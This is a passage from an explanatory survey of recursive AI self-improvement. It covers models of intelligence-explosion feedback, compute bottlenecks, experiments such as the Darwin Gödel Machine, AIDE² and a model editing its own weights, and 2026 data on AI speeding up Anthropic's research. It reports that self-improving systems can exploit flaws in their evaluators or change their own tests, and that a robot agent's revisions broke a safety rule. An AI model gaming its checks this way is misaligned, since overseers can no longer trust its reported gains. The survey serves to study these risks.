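| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
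| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Cost of running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| AI research as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | – |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. The figures for chess and logic solvers are weaker evidence about AI than the others, because those programs work very differently from a language model.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI software improves. Suppose research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If software efficiency also triples, *r* is 1. But other published rates for language models range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for everything that goes into a model. Those rates would put *r* between 0.37 and 2.1.

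Research effort is hard to measure too. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. A head count treats all researchers as equally productive and leaves out their computers. Cunningham and colleagues would rather average the growth of staff, experiment computing and AI labour, weighting each by its share of laboratories' spending, but the laboratories do not publish those shares.

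The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on software that needs less computing power to run, because that increases the number of AI systems doing research, but most of the historical data are about software that needs less computing power to train. A more serious problem is that the computing power available for experiments grew during the same years. If human researchers could not have made their discoveries without the extra computing power, a calculation based on staff alone overstates their contribution.

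### Many researchers, few computers

Brown expected a self-improving AI to stall while it waited for hardware. The modern version of this objection is that a million AI researchers might have only enough computers to run the experiments of a thousand people.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing per researcher, which is the same amount as before if σ is 0, about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, and twice as much if σ is 1. When σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computing, just as extra taxi drivers are useless without extra taxis.

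Give labour *L* and experiment computing *E* equal weights, and start with one unit of each. If σ is 0.5, research effort is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*).

This equals 1 at the start. With *E* fixed at 1, the term 1/*L* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort approaches 2 but never passes it. If σ is 5/6, or about 0.83, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2⁵, or 32. The table shows the factor by which research speeds up when only labour grows.

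| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing has two thirds of the weight and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour makes research only 1.5 times as fast.

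In models of AI and growth, σ is usually between about 0.5 and 0.67. Those figures come largely from studies of how machines replace workers across the economy, and AI research could be quite different. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to see how the laboratories' mix of staff and computing changed with the relative price of the two.

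They got two incompatible answers. When they counted all research computing alike, labour and computing seemed to be good substitutes, with σ above 1. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. Because those models had grown so quickly, a laboratory's larger computers could not run many more experiments of that size, and the same data suggested that σ was close to 0. In the table, σ above 1 leads to acceleration with no ceiling, while σ close to 0 leads to no acceleration.

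The conflict is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models, and laboratories could test this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing teams get or, much more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

Forethought's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many useful experiments, *E* grows along with *L* and the ceiling rises. This reply is good if small experiments are enough, but if experiments have to grow with the largest models, laboratories will use the freed compute to make each experiment bigger instead of running more.

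The computing used to train AI could also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains from better methods appeared only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability is its training computing multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but algorithms help only up to the level of the computing. With computing at 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving them further to 1,000 adds nothing.

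They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for anything else. If the supply of computers stopped growing, researchers might find methods that work at a fixed scale. The historical record can't show whether such methods exist.

Computing power is not fixed, because more capable AI earns its makers more money, which they can spend on more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model, along with a similar one for data. The computing loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

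### More AI workers, and more kinds of work

The models so far measure AI labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because capability increases only when AI can do a new task.

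Neither kind of progress is enough alone. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, in unlimited quantities. The human staff can then all move to the remaining tenth, putting ten times as many people on each of those tasks. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, it would go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage elsewhere (σ = 0.61), which raises the limit to about 370 times what the staff could do without AI.

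If AI instead learns to do every task, but the computers supply only as much AI labour as the human staff does, research can at most double, because total labour only doubles. Acceleration lasts only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and the supply of AI labour grows fast enough. Each condition has its own *r*, and both must be above 1.

To estimate the value for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Under an assumption about how research time is spread over short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting value is 3.45, well above 1, while the value for efficiency is only 1.07.

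In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the evidence, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the evidence is too poor. The simulations are more useful for showing how much efficiency matters, since it was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them. Acceleration lasted in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

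The result supports the critics of seed AI in one respect, because an AI that can do nearly all the tasks may still not set off an acceleration. But the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. AI also never automates all of the research in the model. And if an AI became much better than any person at choosing what to study, this would count only as an ordinary efficiency gain, although many people expect such an AI to change research more than anything else would.

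A different assumption about tasks can make an explosion look much easier. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks automated. That figure assumes σ = 1, so the tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. The article argues that these bottlenecks do matter, but that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

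### How short can a generation be?

When *r* is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects that to happen, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the equation is misleading even before then. It treats improvement as continuous, whereas real systems improve in steps, because an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

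If every generation takes at least some minimum time, the total improvement by any date is finite, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be extraordinary. A score that starts at 10 and squares itself every month never becomes infinite, but it has more than a thousand digits after ten months.

The loops in Ord's examples take from seconds, for improving the software that surrounds a model, to months, for better training, to decades, for a new way of making chips. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve as well.

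Ord thinks progress will likely go through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI takes over and the generations get shorter. Once they can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. This differs from both pictures Yudkowsky offered in 1998, since progress neither stalls nor keeps accelerating.

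A minimum time per generation matters most when *r* is high. Suppose that every generation doubles the quality of the software, that the first takes six months, and that none can take less than one month. If *r* is 3, the minimum takes effect on the fifth generation. If *r* is 1.2, the generations shorten so slowly that the minimum has no effect until the software is 67 million times as good as at the start.

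But if Eth and Davidson are right that full automation would immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two, a training run of several months would hold progress back from the start. They expect efficiency improvements to shorten training runs as well. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but not indefinitely.

### Losses and delays in the pipeline

An AI's discovery has no effect on later research until it reaches the next system. Human reviewers may not have time to check it. It may work in a small model and fail in a large one, or clash with another change. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds these losses into a formula:

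*R* = χ*a*/*s*.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in the AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost, χ is the fraction of that increase left after losses in the pipeline, and *s* is how much the same gain lowers that productivity by using up the easier ideas. (Burtsev writes σ instead of *s*.) A small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades over successive cycles if *R* is below 1.

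In one of Burtsev's examples *a* is 3, *s* is 2, and half of each gain survives, so *R* is 0.75. If three quarters survived, *R* would be 1.125. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by testing and adopting AI-written changes more efficiently, without any change to the AI. This counts against the idea that everything depends on the design of the first self-improving system, because the organisation around it may make the difference.

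The delay before a gain improves research limits how fast progress can accelerate, but it does not affect whether *R* is above 1. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra progress can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers the laboratory has.

The formula also applies to groups of laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own discoveries, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1. Hanson expected a world of many innovators who share their improvements, and Burtsev's result shows how such a world could still have an intelligence explosion.

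Burtsev simulated the time from human-level to superhuman AI with different amounts of feedback. The transition took 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak to cross the threshold, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose these inputs to show the range of possible behaviour, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show that a loop too weak to sustain itself can still save almost two decades. In every case *R* eventually falls back below 1, because the simulations assume a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve.

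### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI was to the threshold in 2026. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their calculation works like this:

1. Suppose an AI gains one point on the index, and this raises research effort by 15%.
2. With *r* at about 1, 15% more research effort eventually makes software about 15% more efficient.
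3. From past models, they estimate that a 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point to the index.
4. The new point raises research effort by another 15%, and the loop sustains itself.

The threshold is therefore about 15% per point. They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have had to be more than nine times as productive.

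At 9%, each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, so the *k* in Yudkowsky's 1998 terms is about 0.6, and an initial gain eventually grows to a little over twice its size. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the loop's current strength.

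The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year while research effort triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The same survey would then put AI above the threshold. Two of the same researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. They listed many reasons an acceleration might stall but found overwhelming evidence for none of them, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

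An acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Suppose a model's cost consists of two equal parts, and AI is good at reducing only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that part, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a program can check the results quickly, as in making code run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Progress could then come in spurts, each ending when there is little left to improve in the easily checked work.

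AI could become steadily better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else, because self-improvement requires only the abilities that help with AI research. Other skills, such as practical judgement in unfamiliar situations, may depend on data that faster research doesn't produce. An AI that has automated its own development could therefore still be far from superhuman in the broad sense that writers meant in the 1990s.

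### What rising budgets show

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI progress comes from people spending ever more resources, not from AI improving itself. If it were improving itself, El Louadi reasons, each advance should take less human effort and computing than the last, but advances have been taking more. By El Louadi's figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over about the same time, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

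The test scores are weak evidence because the maximum score on MMLU is 100%. By 2025 the best models were close to 90%, so another gain of 16 points was impossible. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% adds only five points, though it may be a bigger achievement than the earlier gain.

The spending figures are better evidence, but they show only that each advance takes more work than the last. Every model in this section assumes that, including the ones that predict an explosion. Research effort on chips, for example, rose 18-fold, yet their *r* is about 5. To tell whether progress could sustain itself, El Louadi would have to compare the growth in research with the growth in what it achieved. Cunningham and colleagues make this comparison and get a result close to 1.

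Burtsev adds that total investment affects how fast AI improves but is a poor guide to how close it is to the threshold. A laboratory that doubles its budget may progress faster with the same *R*. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that the threshold is near. People who expect an explosion make that mistake as often as sceptics make the opposite one, which is to treat slow progress as evidence that the threshold is far away.

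El Louadi's claims about the past are better supported. Up to 2025, AI improved while staff and computing grew very quickly, and people supplied nearly all of that growth. If *r* is close to 1 and people stopped adding resources, progress would slow unless AI could supply the extra research effort.

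## 2025 and 2026: experiments with systems that modify themselves

To supply that extra research effort, AI has to become better at making improvements, not only at the tasks people test it on. From 2025, researchers could study this difference in working systems that change their own code or parameters.

A program's skill at programming tests is easy to confuse with its skill at improving itself. Suppose a program rewrites itself and its score on a programming test rises from 20% to 50%. It may also have become better at finding the next improvement, since that is a programming job too. But that job may need a skill the test doesn't measure, and the easy improvements may already have been made.

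### A test for the improver

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls the procedure that proposes changes the "improver" and sets out a direct way to test it:

1. Make two copies of the same starting system.
2. Let an earlier version of the improver work on one copy and a later version on the other, with equal budgets.
3. Compare the results on tasks that played no part in the work.

A single run isn't enough to tell whether the improver is getting better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. In the paper's example, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Someone who saw an early improver work on A and a later one on B might think the improver had become eight times as good, even if it hadn't changed.

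Few researchers have run this test. Of 90 studies that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 26 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, and only four of those compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and on equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of them, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system's score and the updated one added 7.2, or 47% more. This is good evidence of one recursive step. Progress would accelerate only if there were many such steps and each outweighed the growing difficulty of the problems. The test can't measure how much harder the problems become, because both improvers start from the same place.

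### Levels of self-improvement

By 2026 researchers had several scales for measuring how far a system had progressed. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) uses four levels. "Updater" is the paper's term for the procedure that turns experience into lasting changes.

| Level | What the system changes | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because it follows a fixed plan | Only that the original design is good |
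| 1 | Its plan for the current task | It can correct itself, but it keeps nothing afterwards |
| 2 | Its model or the code around it, using a fixed updater | It can keep what it learns |
| 3 | The updater as well | It may be better at improving, if a comparison of old and new updaters confirms this |

Only level 3 is strictly recursive. A system at that level can change its own updater, but the changes may not improve it. EURISKO, for example, introduced bugs when it edited its control loop.

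*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) defines levels of self-improvement from 0 to 5 and puts more weight on evidence. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) applied these levels to a simulated robot that could change only the text given to its language model. The robot reached level 3, where gains carry over to new tasks. It adopted one change at level 4, where a system improves how it improves, but repeated runs did not show a clear advantage. It did not reach level 5, which requires an independent evaluator to verify the recursive gain. Some of its revised versions touched the table in two test episodes, which broke a safety rule the researchers had set in advance.

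*递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, ranks systems by which part they change. Level 2 systems change the code around a model, and level 3 systems change the model itself. "Level 3" can therefore mean a system that revises its updater, one whose gains carry over to new tasks, or one that edits its own parameters. A system can do any one of these without the other two.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

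The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files. Each round had four steps:

1. The program chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studied the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
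3. It wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent tried ten programming tasks, and more if it did well. It joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

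The language model stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. The new code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved there, but that agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

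Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made every change. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full version kept improving. Letting the improver change seems to have helped, but the improvers in the two runs were soon modifying different agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the later improvers were. The researchers left open whether more than 80 rounds would have brought further gains.

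The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this successor guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented it as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. The user typically provides the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

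AlphaEvolve improved the training of Gemini, the family of models that proposes its changes. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

These figures show why a large improvement to one part may do little for the whole. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the routine accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training also does not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving, unless Google uses the time saved to train a better Gemini.

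Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a simpler system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model and keeps each edit that improves the model's score on a validation test. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it works directly on a learning algorithm. But improving the small model does not improve the agent. A laboratory could change that by applying the discoveries to the model that runs the agent.

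Keeping only improvements can also lead a search into a dead end. Twice in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, at rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent but had better descendants. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both agents.

### AIDE²

The company Weco applied the same idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE². An inner agent tries to improve programs on a set of research tasks, such as training a model to a higher score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite if the inner agent, with the same budget, then scores higher on data it couldn't see.

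In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four sets of tasks not used in the run, the final agent did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One of these sets was weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run.

The most important changes were to search and memory. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and sent the language model its whole history each time. The final agent switched between five strategies and sent a short summary instead, which made its prompts roughly 7 to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can cover more attempts. Some of the new code did nothing useful. For example, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky high scores never changed its choice.

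The seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates that if a loop tests 99 changes that make no difference, random variation in the scores will still produce about four new records. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged just over four. The calculation is only a rough guide, because many rewrites make an agent worse or fail to run, which leaves fewer chances for lucky records. The results on outside tasks are much better evidence that the final agent had improved.

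Successes also became rarer. The first six proposals produced two, the next 79 produced five, and the last 14 produced none. Records become rarer in any long series of trials, so this does not necessarily mean that the problems were getting harder.

The engineers' agent made all of these improvements. It remained the outer agent for the whole run, and each new version became the next one for it to improve. Huxiu wrongly describes the improved system as taking over the next round of research.

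Srikanth and colleagues tested that possibility separately, in what they call an "ignition test". They did three runs of 50 steps with the agent discovered at step 47 in the outer role, and another three with the engineers' agent in that role. All six runs started from the same inner agent. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers'. The discovered agent's runs approached their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent may therefore improve the inner agent faster, but three runs each were too few to tell, and more would have been too expensive.

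### A model that edits its own weights

None of these systems directly edited the parameters, or weights, of the language model it relied on. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to a copy of its own weights. In each session, the model could run code on them up to 200 times and run itself 20 times to answer practice maths problems or record its internal states. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out which weights to change.

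The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added the same amount to one type of setting throughout much of the network, after which fewer answers reached the length limit. The original model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit seems to have helped more by reducing this repetition than by improving the model's mathematical skill.

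Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model ever edited itself. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and accuracy rose each time. Improvements that built on one another would produce this pattern, but three unrelated edits would also come out in rising order one time in six by chance. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds for later work.

They also damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of numbers in one layer with noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty part and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. It also changed 19 parts that weren't damaged. If it had changed only the faulty part, the same repair would have restored accuracy to 55%. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with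 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them.

These results partly answer the objection that a model can't understand itself because its program doesn't explain its weights. The largest model learned something useful about its weights by running experiments on them. Its understanding was still very limited, as the 19 unnecessary repairs show.

### The cost of checking changes

In AIDE², testing a rewrite took far more computation than proposing it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this overhead in other systems by running six methods on software tasks with two language models. In three of the more elaborate methods, checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million to do the 89 tasks themselves.

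A much simpler method keeps one short set of notes and revises them after failures, without testing the revisions. It matched or beat the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in every setting, and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average.

The elaborate methods might be worthwhile over a longer period, because they spend tokens on improvements early and benefit later. In one setting, a method called Meta-Harness spent 578 million tokens on improving itself and then needed about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note-keeping method. If it had stopped changing itself after the 89 tasks and kept that advantage, it would have needed about 1,600 more tasks to make up for the tokens it spent. A company with a steady supply of similar work could plausibly have that many.

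High checking costs also limit how much a cleverer improver can save. If checking makes up 75% of the cost, an improver that made the same proposals for free would reduce the total by only 25%. If checking makes up 93.6%, the saving would be about 6%. An improver that needs fewer attempts can save more, because every bad proposal also has to be tested.

ELITE, a method from November 2026, is designed to avoid most of the testing. It reads the code of several candidates and combines the parts that fit together, without comparing the candidates' scores on tasks. According to Huxiu, it reached 85.6% on a harder version of SWE-bench, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and was about 8.8 times as fast.

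### When the evaluator stops tracking the goal

Checks that are easy to run can also be wrong. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a model whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its task. Self-improving systems can also learn to exploit flaws in their evaluators.

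Even a sound test becomes less reliable when a loop uses it repeatedly, because some changes get high scores by luck. In one group's experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. A stricter rule for accepting changes reduced that to zero. It is also risky to let a system change the test itself. Systems could do this in 14 of the 90 studies, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside standard as a check.

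Most of these loops work on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Their success may be only weak evidence that they would work on tasks that are harder to test, such as choosing research questions.

### Why the loops mostly change surrounding code

Most of these systems change their "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents, recursive self-improvement now refers to loops that improve something outside the model while the model stays frozen.

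The main reason is the amount of computing required. A system can try out a new prompt or search method on a few tasks, but to test a new learning algorithm it usually has to train a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite a training program and produce a new language model, but its makers left this out because of the computing it would need. They acknowledge that the fixed model limits what their system can do.

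A better harness can still produce large gains, such as the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, but these gains come from making better use of abilities the model already has. If the harness reaches the limit of those abilities, further progress depends on someone training a better model.

### What people still supplied

People also chose the goals and wrote the tests. The table lists what they provided in each case.

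| System | Starting model | Goal and tests | Budget or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for the Polyglot tests | Existing programming tasks | 80 rounds, about two weeks for the SWE-bench run |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | A problem statement, a first program and an evaluator | Computing power and experts' time |
| autoresearch | An existing language model | A training program and a validation test | Computing power |
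| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer agent, Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one | Three kinds of research task with hidden scores | A fixed amount of money per task |
| Self-rewriting model | Qwen3.5 27B | 3,000 practice maths problems | 20 runs of the model per session |

Writing a good goal can be much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions so that the system would produce valid ones. A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, but that today people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

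### Are any of these seed AIs?

None of the three systems is a seed AI in the full sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest in form to the seed AI of the late 1990s, because its modified agents go on to modify themselves. But most of its intelligence is in a language model that it can't change. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but the new agent wasn't shown to be better at making improvements. The self-rewriting model changed the source of its own intelligence, though only for one round at a time.

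These experiments also don't support the hope that a seed could start with very little intelligence, because people had to build a fairly capable system before self-modification was any use. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had only two tools and simple instructions, but it relied on a model that a company had already trained on an enormous amount of text. Among the models set to edit their own weights, the smallest couldn't even begin.

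This is closer to Yudkowsky's larger project of 2001. Most of these systems fit its first stage, in which self-modification only runs in the background. The sessions in which a model edited its own weights are an early attempt at the second stage, in which the AI rewrites itself, but the edited model has not yet been used to make the next edits.

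## 2026: how much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it

The companies that train leading models run a much larger loop than any of these experiments, in which their staff use the newest model to help build the next one. By 2026 some of the companies were publishing figures on AI's share of the code, its share of the research, and the change in the pace of progress. AI can write a very large share of a company's code while speeding up its progress only modestly.

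Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day, four of them writing code and four deciding what to build and studying the results. If AI does 90% of the coding, the same work takes 4.4 hours, so the engineer can do about 1.8 times as much in a day. If checking the AI's code adds two hours, that falls to 1.25 times. The next model may not arrive any sooner if the engineer spends the saved time waiting for an experiment.

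### Shares of the code and of the research

In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold in the second quarter. By its account, code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when Claude could work alone for longer. The company warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. If it counted code the same way in both quarters, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. No published estimate of Anthropic's research progress rose nearly as much, so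 the warning applies even more strongly to the later figure.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude's share freed staff to spend all their time on the other 74%, they and Claude together would have done about 1.35 times as much work as the same staff alone. The true gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

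Benjamin Todd, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated from Anthropic's data. If the trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation depends on the assumption that the last tasks to hand over are no harder than the first.

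In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually works on questions that somebody else has chosen, so the second target includes much of the research judgement that people would still supply under the first.

### Trials with software developers

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

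That result describes tools that are now nearly two years old. In its follow-up, METR (2026) found that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. These figures probably understate the speedup, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others withheld the tasks where they most wanted AI's help. This made it harder for METR to run the fair comparison that had made the first trial convincing.

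The gap between belief and measurement matters because companies often rely on what their staff tell them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the survey gave little support for that conclusion.

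### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

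They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
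| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

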